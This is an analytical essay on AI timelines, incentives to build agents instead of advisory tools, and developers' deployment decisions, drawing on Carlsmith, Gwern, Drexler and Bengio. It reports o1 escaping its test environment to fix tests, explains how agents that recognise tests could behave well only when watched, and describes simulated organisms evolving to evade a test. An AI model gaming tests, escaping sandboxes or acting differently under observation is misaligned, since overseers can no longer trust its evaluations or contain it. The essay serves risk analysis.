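Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to happen within six to 18. His review rests mainly on five measures:

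| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
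| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by more. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

Three of the five measures concern mathematics and software, where programs can check the answers and AI is strongest. Forecasts of the share of work done with AI missed by much less. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, which makes the revenue figures less certain. Even so, the superforecasters' revenue forecast of $90 billion was too low, because Anthropic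 alone was at $81 billion a year by the end of October. Todd's forecast of $225 billion may prove too high.

Forecasts for 2025 were much better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was also fairly close for fixing software faults and using a computer. It was badly wrong only for Cybench, a hacking test, where it was 20 percentage points too low. Cotra, whose 2020 model had been far too slow, overestimated results on nearly every benchmark in her forecasts for 2025. But she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she had underestimated revenue, expecting $17 billion for the leading companies when the figure was $30.5 billion.

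In January 2026, Cotra also named five tasks that she thought AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five that it probably would not. By August, agents were reaching them roughly 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Agents were far ahead of schedule in mathematics but only about on schedule in organising events, and none was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

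The record doesn't show that the most aggressive forecast is always the best. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described very rapid progress towards superhuman AI. The group estimated in August that events were moving at 70% to 90% of that pace. The scenario is still one of the more accurate forecasts, and much better than the surveys. This track record is the main reason to pay attention to the group's newest forecast, and also a reason to expect it to be somewhat early.

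### What the leaders of DeepMind expect

In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

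Shane Legg sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In November, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* that he provisionally estimates a 65% chance of it before 2028.

Legg's milestone requires more breadth but less skill than Carlsmith's APS system, so an agent could meet either standard first. Hassabis's milestone is much harder than both. Legg and Hassabis also help run a company trying to build what they predict. If Hassabis's forecast slips as much as company leaders' six-month predictions do in Todd's findings, his two to three years would become two to nine years.

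### The case for longer timelines

One argument for later dates is that people adopt new technology slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable. On their view, after a method is invented, companies still have to build products around it and reorganise their work, which can take decades. Consistent with this, a study covered by AI Forecast Ledger in October found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because the people reviewing the code became the bottleneck.

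Slow adoption is a good reason to expect a gradual effect on GDP, but it has little bearing on the first premise. An intelligence service could afford and use a powerful agent long before most businesses had reorganised around one.

A better argument is that the abilities still missing may be the ones that improve least with more computation. Epoch AI could project benchmark scores to 2030, but not when AI would match skilled people at every cognitive task, because some tasks showed no improvement with scale and others have no benchmark. Running a business or a military campaign depends on judgment that programs cannot check, and Cotra thinks poor reliability and judgment would also hurt an agent planning a wedding. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, sets his own forecast later than his model's, partly because developers may run short of suitable training data. His colleague Brendan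 Halstead adds that agents' poor reasoning about what is true, or their failure to do what users want, could limit the gains from better technical skills.

But such gaps can close quickly. In September 2025, Epoch AI gave proving a substantial new theorem without human help as an example of a task on which scaling had brought little improvement, and within a year AI was doing it.

A delay would also have to be very long to make the first premise false, because the premise allows until 2070. Suppose that training an AI with broad strategic judgment takes a trillion times as much computation as developers can afford today, that their spending stops growing now, and that algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold. If hardware improves as in the worked example, developers could still afford the training by about 2065. The premise would be false only if hardware and algorithms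 stopped improving well before then, or if the missing abilities required something that no amount of computation and research could supply in 44 years.

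## Why developers build agents rather than tools that only advise

Most people who pay for work don't care whether an agent does it, but they may get agents anyway if agents are the cheapest option. Carlsmith gives the example of tables that are flammable only because flammable wood is the cheapest material. If fireproof wood cost the same, the incentive to make flammable tables would disappear. The incentive to build agents likewise depends on what else could do the work and at what price.

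Carlsmith lists several reasons why developers might choose alternatives to agents. Many tasks, such as translating a text or classifying a protein, don't seem to need planning. Specialisation has benefits, and a specialised program may need to know little about the wider world. Some buyers may avoid agents because they are risky or might deserve moral concern. He still expects strong incentives to build agents, because they are useful, they may be the cheapest systems to train, and planning may develop in capable systems even if nobody wants it to.

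### Why planning is useful

Carlsmith gives the most weight to agents' usefulness. Launching a product, running an experiment or winning an election requires choosing actions by their likely results, often in new situations that allow little trial and error. So do many smaller jobs within these projects, such as dividing up a budget or keeping investors informed. A system that could not plan would leave much of this work to people.

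The economist Thompson (2026) similarly argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that telling a machine what to do in every possible situation would take far too much work, while stating a goal takes little. A lawyer whose car makes an odd noise asks a mechanic to fix it, because working out the repair and then dictating each step would take far longer.

Strategic awareness is also useful. A system that negotiates contracts, for example, has to understand what the other side wants and what each side could do if the talks failed. It would be hard to teach a system this without also teaching it a good deal about power.

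Planning can help even a system that only answers questions. A program that forecasts wheat prices may do better if it plans which data to collect and which lines of reasoning to follow. Developers would therefore still want systems that plan, even if those systems could not act in the world.

Carlsmith is wary of taking this argument too far. People have often claimed that a machine would need some ability because humans use it for the same task, and he thinks their record is poor. In 2021, for example, it was unclear whether the AlphaStar program did any high-level planning when it played StarCraft, a complex strategy game that might seem to require it. Similarly, a squirrel burying nuts may not be planning for the winter, even if it seems to be.

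### Agents as the cheapest or accidental result

Many useful tasks have little training data, so building a separate program for each would be slow. It may be cheaper to train one system that learns new tasks quickly and then adapt it to each task. Carlsmith suggests that the best way to build such a system could be to train planners with a broad picture of the world, for instance by having many of them interact in a simulated environment. A customer who only wanted invoices processed would then get a planner adapted to that task.

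Strategic awareness may be even harder to leave out. Language models learn from internet text that includes plenty about elections, corporate takeovers and computers being switched off. A developer would have to make a special effort to keep a model from learning about these things.

Planning could also appear by accident. Training may produce it in a system meant for something else, such as predicting text, if planning helps the system score well, and the developer may be unable to tell. A system might also infer strategically important facts from data that looked harmless. Several programs that are not agents could, when connected, behave like an agent even if nobody designed them to.

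Whether training produces planning by accident depends partly on how useful planning is, because training is most likely to produce planning where it improves the score. Carlsmith says it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) makes the best-known early case for building something other than agents. Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, was explaining why it did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his complaints was that the institute simply assumed such an AI would be an agent.

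Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the user the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He said that both a tool and an agent start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then displays that action with its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Practically all the software he knew of could run as a tool. Even Watson, the IBM program that had competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its candidate answers with a score for each. He concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how artificial general intelligence would work.

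Karnofsky also answered several objections. He argued that a tool that needed more data could explain what to collect and why, instead of collecting it itself. A tool could also help improve its own design for a fixed number of rounds, and the result would be another tool. Some people objected that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would not stop to use a careful theory of safe AI either, so the remedy was security measures to prevent them from launching an agent.

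That may be a good answer to the Singularity Institute, but it gives no reason to doubt Carlsmith's second premise. If developers would build agents to get ahead of rivals, they have incentives to build them, whatever the best remedy is.

Karnofsky's strongest argument for tools also shows how easily they can become agents. If a program calculates the best action in one step and displays it in another, anyone who controls the code can replace the display step with one that carries out the action. A system administrator who replied to Karnofsky described doing this routinely. He writes a program that answers a question, and once its answers are reliable, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. People have more reason to make this change as they come to trust a tool's advice.

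A tool that only advises might even recommend that its owner use it as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources its owner has. The AI may be the most capable of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent.

### Gwern's case that agents will win

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools on both economic value and intelligence. The economic argument starts from the fact that people rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver wants directions in order to reach a destination, and an investor wants stock tips in order to make money.

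The people who carry out or approve a tool's advice also slow the process down. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. If a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system, for example, improving the software can at most double the system's speed.

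As AI gets faster, keeping a person involved takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an AI takes ten hours to draft a design and an engineer takes one hour to approve it. Removing the engineer would save 9% of the total time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the draft takes six minutes, and removing the engineer would save 91%.

At some point, the person may even make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters originally chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Gwern reports that from around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

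Gwern argues that a system learns more efficiently when it can choose what to examine, how long to think and which data to collect. Suppose a program has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, and can learn whether any given number is above or below it. If the numbers are chosen at random, it needs roughly 1,000 to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. If it can choose each number itself, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs only ten. Acting also helped AlphaGo, which reached about professional level by training to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

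The best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, because an agent can choose to only give advice. But customers choose between existing products, and a real agent may cost more than a tool or act when it should only have advised.

The economic argument is the stronger of the two. Gwern uses "agency" so broadly that it covers a network choosing which parts of a sentence to focus on. The program that finds the cut-off in ten steps also makes choices, but it has no information about the world. The other argument therefore shows that making choices helps a system learn, but not that an intelligent system has to be a powerful AI agent in Carlsmith's sense. Language models also acquired much of their knowledge from fixed collections of text, so a developer can add a fairly small amount of agency to a model that learned mostly by prediction.

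Gwern allows for exceptions to the economic argument and expects people to prefer agents unless the agents are "considerably worse". The law and fear of rare disasters could also slow adoption. Agents are considerably worse than a professional on most of the freelance projects that the Center for AI Safety tested, so a client who wants good results still needs a person.

### Drexler's services and the automated chief executive

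*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes another alternative. Drexler objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals. He expects something more like an economy of AI services, in which one service translates, another designs chips and a third looks for faults in the designs. He argues that together these services could do whatever a general agent could, including the research needed to create new services.

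In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler allowed that people will build agents, but said that in his picture "agents are not central, they are products". A company that wants a bridge could buy a design from one service, have a second one test it and let its own engineers decide what to build. Each service would have a limited task and budget. Handing the whole project to an agent would give the company little that it couldn't get from the services. An agent would appeal more to someone who wanted to hand over money and get more back without supervising how it was made.

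Carlsmith replies that many of Drexler's arguments concern agents that improve themselves or have unlimited goals, and an APS system need not have either trait. An agent that spends a week breaking into one network and then stops could still be an APS system. So someone can accept most of what Drexler says and still expect strong incentives to build such agents.

Combining services can also produce an agent, as Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive shows. Suppose a bicycle company uses the four programs he describes. The first proposes three plans, and the second and third assess them:

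| Plan | Predicted gain in earnings | Chance that human judges would find it legal and ethical |
|---|---|---|
| Cut prices | $2 million | 99% |
| Lobby for a tariff on imported bicycles | $12 million | 95% |
| Buy the main competitor | $30 million | 40% |

The company requires at least a 90% chance of approval, which rules out the purchase. The software selects the tariff campaign, and the fourth program divides it into jobs for other systems, such as writing to legislators and designing advertisements.

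By Carlsmith's test, the four programs together are an agentic planner, because someone who knew the company's objective and the system's forecasts could predict that the system would choose the tariff campaign, and that it would switch to cutting prices if the campaign looked likely to fail. This is true even though no single program has higher earnings as its goal. The second would predict a loss as readily as a gain, and the third has no information about money. The system also has at least some strategic awareness, because the second program can't estimate the value of the campaign without a model of how governments make decisions and how companies influence them.

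The programs are tools if a human director reads the forecasts, asks questions and often rejects the top plan. But if the programs produce 300 plans a day and the director approves them all, the company behaves just as it would without a director. Carlsmith agrees that a human step makes no difference if it doesn't meaningfully constrain what the system does. Many real companies would fall in between, and whether the system counts as an agent would depend on how often the director's judgment changed the outcome.

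Building a system from modules therefore does not remove the incentive to build agents. It does let people inspect a plan before it is carried out, but Carlsmith thinks they will be under pressure to stop doing so as the software gets faster and human review causes more of the delay. Drexler disagrees.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

The most ambitious current attempt to build a non-agent comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", roughly the means to affect the world. It aims to build a "Scientist AI" that is highly intelligent but has very little goal-directedness and very limited affordances.

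The core of the design is a program that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the training data would distinguish "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true". The predictor could then learn, for example, to explain why people write that they want to survive without learning to imitate them.

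Training would also never reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Its score would depend only on how well it explained a fixed set of data, so influencing readers would not raise that score. A chatbot, by contrast, can learn to flatter users if its developer rewards answers they like.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most

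*C* × *R*.

Suppose all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make dangerous ones 1,000 times as common, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Those numbers are only an illustration. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fitted together, and that *C* is small because nothing in training favours harm. It describes what the data labelling must achieve but doesn't give a finished method. It also assumes that true explanations will be more useful to the predictor than imitation, which experiments would have to confirm.

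Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of this research, and the formal safety case followed in July. But LawZero doesn't plan to demonstrate its first working products until 2027, so nobody can yet compare their price and performance with those of agents.

It also has far less money than its competitors. Its initial $40 million is about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every nine hours in the third quarter of 2026. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with Bengio, reports that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice. They also think that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

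Even if the Scientist AI arrives in time, it may not replace many agents. It will first be used to monitor other companies' AI systems, estimating the chance that an action would cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. A good monitor would make agents safer, and so more attractive to deploy. LawZero writes in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that separate code will handle any actions the Scientist AI needs to take, such as searching for information. This resembles the automated chief executive, where one program predicts and others act. LawZero is already researching agentic extensions, though the formal safety case does not cover larger agents built around the predictor.

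Scientist AI could reduce the demand for agents more among customers who mainly want an answer they can trust. A drug company that wants to know whether a compound is toxic might prefer a predictor whose answers aren't meant to please anyone. Such a predictor would be less useful to a company that wants an AI to run its laboratory.

### How language models became agents

In 2021, Carlsmith thought that the AI systems of the time lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. He put this partly down to the limits of what developers could build, but thought it might also indicate which kinds of system would matter most economically. Developers have since put much effort into building agents, so the systems of 2021 were a poor guide to which kinds would matter most.

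Turning a language model into an agent takes little additional software. A program sends the model a goal and a list of available actions, such as searching the web or running a command. The model writes the next action to take. The program carries it out, adds the result to the text and prompts the model again, repeating this until the model reports that it has finished. Karnofsky describes this as replacing the step that displays the answer with one that acts on it.

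Within weeks of OpenAI offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, someone connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. Developers later gave language models access to the live internet, and startups such as Adept set out to turn models into agents.

The early results were poor, and for a while neither side of the debate had clearly won. Language models were more general than defenders of tools had expected, but much less agentic than critics of tools had expected of such capable systems. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* revisited Karnofsky's 2012 post because it contained a relatively concrete forecast. His claim that capable AI could run as a tool had held up well, since most people used chatbots that way.

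Developers then trained their models to act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Opponents of building superhuman AI wrote the page, but the companies' descriptions of their products support this point. Thompson quotes OpenAI as saying its staff give its coding agent, Codex, "repetitive, well-scoped tasks" such as renaming parts of a program and writing tests. Anthropic has said that its coding agent, Claude Code, can work continuously for several hours on tasks that take thousands of steps.

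Of Carlsmith's arguments, this history most strongly supports the one from usefulness, because companies built agents deliberately and sold them to willing customers. He was also right that adapting one general system would be cheaper than building a program for every task, and that training on internet text would teach models about their strategic situation. But he suggested that developers might train planners first and then adapt them to particular tasks. Instead, developers first trained models to predict text and did most of the training in how to act later.

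There is less evidence that planning appears by accident. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. Nobody had asked for that particular plan, but OpenAI had trained o1 to solve difficult problems, so its ability to plan was hardly surprising.

Drexler described agents as products, which has held up fairly well, since customers mostly give them limited tasks that end. He also described many different services, which fits less well, because much of the intelligence behind the several products customers see comes from one general model, which may write code, answer medical questions and plan a business.

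### How much people let agents do

Agents are still a small part of most people's work. According to Benjamin Todd, 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI by the end of 2025. That figure includes chatbots that only give advice, so the share involving agents must have been smaller. The number of agents that hardware could support has since grown quickly, but this doesn't measure how many agents people use.

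It is also easier to find out how long an agent can work than how long people let it work without intervening. Claude Code can work continuously for several hours, but a user can still interrupt it after five minutes or require approval for every command.

Approving every step an agent takes soon becomes impractical. If an agent takes 3,000 steps and a person spends 20 seconds checking each one, the checking takes almost 17 hours. An engineer who costs $120 an hour would cost $2,000 for that time. If the same task would take the engineer a week without the agent, at a cost of $4,800, checking alone would use up more than 40% of the possible saving. Users who want most of the benefit have to let the agent take most steps without approval.

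Developers who build agents can still require approval for the steps that matter most. In Ethan Mollick's business experiment, the agent read public agendas but asked before sending records requests. Reading a public document has little effect on anyone else, but a request sent to a government office is hard to take back.

Agents make mistakes, which is a strong reason not to give them more freedom. Having people review agents' code slows the work, and Gwern expects this kind of delay to push people out of the process. But developers can't easily do without reviewers while agents still make so many errors. People will probably give agents the most autonomy in work that a program can check, and the least where mistakes are serious and hard to notice.

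The demand for agents has nevertheless become much clearer since 2021. Developers have invested so much in agents since then that a probability above 90% for the second premise now seems reasonable, compared with Carlsmith's 80%. Most of the remaining doubt is about strategic awareness, because a company that buys a coding agent has no obvious need for it to understand political power. But the agent will probably have that knowledge anyway, since its developer would have to spend extra to remove it.

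## What a developer gains by deploying, and who bears the risk

Demand for agents gives a developer a reason to build one, but the developer must still decide whether a particular system is safe enough to release. Carlsmith divides this decision into what the developer believes about the system and what the developer expects to gain or lose if the system turns out to be safe or unsafe. "Safe" here means the system would not seek power in unintended ways in any situation it meets after deployment.

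A developer faces this choice even if it has no rivals. If *p* is its estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe, the expected value of deploying is

(1 − *p*) × (gain if safe) + *p* × (gain if unsafe − loss if unsafe).

The developer compares deploying the system with the alternatives, such as testing it for longer, retraining it or scrapping it. Few developers would calculate this explicitly, and Carlsmith calls his framework a toy model.

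Suppose a safe system would earn its developer $10 billion, while an unsafe one would earn $2 billion before anyone noticed the problem and then cost the developer $50 billion. Deploying the system has a higher expected payoff than scrapping it if the developer puts the chance that it is unsafe below about 17%. Suppose also that another six months of tests would cost $1 billion and catch half of all unsafe systems. At a 5% chance, the tests would save an expected $1.2 billion and be worth the money, but at 4% they would save only $960 million, and the developer would skip them.

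A small difference in a developer's estimate of the risk can therefore decide how long it keeps testing. Carlsmith lists several things that affect the accuracy of that estimate, including how hard the developer has looked for problems, how closely its tests resemble real use, and whether the system is deceiving the developer. A developer that has hardly looked for problems may sincerely report a low risk.

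### Profit, research and public benefits

Profit is the easiest gain to measure. The agent in the earlier cost example does an hour's work for $5, compared with $120 for an engineer, if we ignore failures and checking. If the developer charges $40, it earns $35 and the customer saves $80, though the engineer may lose the work. Investors evidently expect large profits. Thompson cites figures that show private investment in AI worldwide rising from $5 billion in 2013 to $150 billion in 2024. Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the company's share filing.

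A developer can also use an agent to build better AI. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, under the name "closing the loop". If an agent works only on its developer's own research, it has no outside customers, so the developer has one less reason to make it reliable. Staff would still notice bad work, but they might miss an agent that did good work while pursuing another goal.

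Public benefits give even an unselfish developer a reason to deploy. If an agent could make a drug that saves 100,000 people a year available a year sooner, then spending an extra year testing the agent would result in 100,000 more deaths. Concern for others can therefore favour either speed or caution. The evidence for public benefits is weaker than the evidence for profit, because the best models of 2026 are much better at mathematics than at biology, at least by OpenAI's own test scores.

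Carlsmith also lists prestige and the thrill of discovery as motives, and cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that the prospect of discovery is "too sweet". These motives are hard to measure, but researchers do build agents as an end in itself. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) noted in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that, besides the economic and military incentives, many people in machine learning were explicitly pursuing more agentic systems as a research goal.

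A developer would get some of these gains even if the system were unsafe. The developer might earn money for years before anything went wrong, or expect to contain the damage when it did.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Armed forces already want these systems. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in February 2026 that the US military and intelligence agencies were using its Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. At the time, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI had made their models available on unclassified systems and had lifted their ordinary safeguards as part of their agreements with the military.

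Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use". Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. He did not rule out autonomous weapons permanently, and said that Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable. According to DW, a Pentagon spokesman replied that the military had no interest in either use. The disagreement was therefore partly about who should decide which uses to allow, since the Pentagon insisted on a permission it said it did not plan to use.

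Between 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. These actions went much further than cancelling a contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record justifying them as "slim". In May, eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to provide AI for classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop (2026).

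The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted legally. In August, the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

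Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A powerful customer can therefore make caution expensive, and a smaller company might not have been able to afford to refuse. But Anthropic did refuse, so the incentive did not sway every developer. The dispute was also over how people may use a system, so it is weaker evidence of how a government would treat a developer that feared the system itself might seek power. The appeals court's reasoning could still extend to that case, because any safeguard that lets an AI refuse an order could also look like a military weakness.

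### Reasons for caution

A developer also has selfish reasons to be careful. Nobody will buy a cleaning robot that kills the cat, so if developers can't give robots the right objectives, they will probably sell few robots, and those robots will do little harm. Carlsmith expects self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they are common. They may perhaps be safer than they need to be, if earlier, less safe versions could already have replaced worse human drivers.

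Accidents can also be extremely expensive. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in 2018 and 2019, cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders, according to estimates Carlsmith cites. Regulators and the public may turn against a developer whose system does serious harm.

In a large enough catastrophe, developers and their families would suffer with everyone else. Carlsmith compares this to a doomsday virus, which all its makers have a strong reason not to release. But people have often risked their lives for power, glory, a cause or a discovery, especially when they thought the risk was small.

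Anthropic's share filing shows that a developer can acknowledge such a danger and carry on. In it, the company warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger.

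### Why passing tests is weak evidence

Commercial incentives favor caution most when the developer can see a system misbehave. Even a reckless company will test a product before selling it, and will hold back an agent that ignores instructions or crashes its computers. Carlsmith worries more about an agent that is useful and behaves well in every test but then seeks power in a situation the tests did not include.

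Testing can't rule out rare dangerous actions. If an agent completes 10,000 varied tasks without a dangerous action, we can be 95% confident that its true rate on similar tasks is below three in 10,000. An agent that does a million tasks a day could still take up to 300 dangerous actions in that time. Conditions after deployment will also differ from those in the tests, because the world changes and the agent may gain new knowledge and abilities.

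Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that an agent is safe if the agent can recognise the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is unsafe, and that safe agents always pass. If only one unsafe agent in ten would pass, passing lowers the chance to 1.1%. If nine in ten would pass because they behave well whenever someone is watching, the chance falls only to 9.1%. A developer that wrongly assumed the first case would underestimate the chance that its agent is unsafe by a factor of about eight.

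This can happen even in fairly simple systems. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms reproduced. His program measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. When Ofria randomised the test conditions, they evolved to speed up their reproduction at random, only some of the time, so some passed the test and reproduced faster afterwards.

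### The brilliant chimpanzees

Even a developer that suspects a system is dangerous may find it hard not to use the system. Carlsmith illustrates this by imagining that scientists engineer chimpanzees much more intelligent than humans, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, cure cancers and devise excellent military and business strategies. But they don't care about helping people, and would take power if that got them more food and entertainment.

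Then a new pandemic begins, and everyone knows that the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine. If no one asked them, people would soon die, while the danger of asking seems remote. Other people want help to win an election or make a billion dollars. As more people use the chimpanzees, the chimpanzees gain influence and face more situations in which taking power would benefit them, and their good behaviour in the laboratory doesn't show what they would do in those situations.

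The thought experiment assumes that the chimpanzees have selfish motives, so it is no evidence that AI systems would have them. Developers also have far more control over how they train an AI than the scientists have over a chimpanzee's character. The story is more convincing about how people would behave, because it assumes only that the benefits are large and immediate and that some people will accept the risk, not that anyone is foolish or malicious. People also give up more power with some requests than with others. Scientists can test a vaccine before using it, but an army that follows a strategy it can't evaluate has handed over some of its power.

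### When private gain and public loss diverge

A decision that is sensible for the developer may still be bad for everyone else. Economists call a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. Let *b* be the developer's gain from deploying, *B* the gain to everyone else, *p* the chance of disaster, *H* the total harm it would do, and *s* the share of that harm that the developer would bear. Deployment pays the developer but leaves society worse off on average when

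*s* × *p* × *H* < *b* < *p* × *H* − *B*.

Suppose that by deploying an agent, a developer gains $10 billion and other people gain $20 billion, but there is a 1% chance of $10 trillion in harm, of which the developer would bear 1%. The expected harm is $100 billion. The developer's share of that is $1 billion, so its expected net gain is $9 billion. Society as a whole gains $30 billion against the full $100 billion in expected harm, an expected net loss of $70 billion.

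With these stakes, the developer would deploy at any risk below 10%, while society would want it to stop at 0.3%. If the developer had to pay for all of the harm, it would refuse any risk above 0.1%, because it still wouldn't receive the $20 billion that goes to others. This would prevent the bad deployments, but also the good ones with risks between 0.1% and 0.3%.

A 1% share of the harm is a plausible assumption. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so if the company caused $10 trillion in damage and paid out all of that cash, it would cover 1.3% of the damage. Its shareholders would also lose the value of their shares, but most of the harm would still fall on other people.

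Financial disclosure has the same gap, because its purpose is to protect investors. The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Chakravorti objects that the section covers little of the risk to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

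Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change, where emitters bear little of the harm their emissions cause. The comparison is imperfect, because a catastrophe caused by AI could harm its developer immediately, while the harm from emissions is slow and spread out. But a single deployment, like a single emission, may add little to the total risk. If a developer releases 50 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 39%.

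### When accepting some danger makes sense

Someone who counted everyone's interests equally might still accept some risk of extinction, if the benefits were large enough. The economist Charles Jones tried to work out how much. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as

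*v* ≤ *g*/*δ*,

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. The ratio *g*/*δ* is 10, so society should start the AI, then turn it off once people are rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

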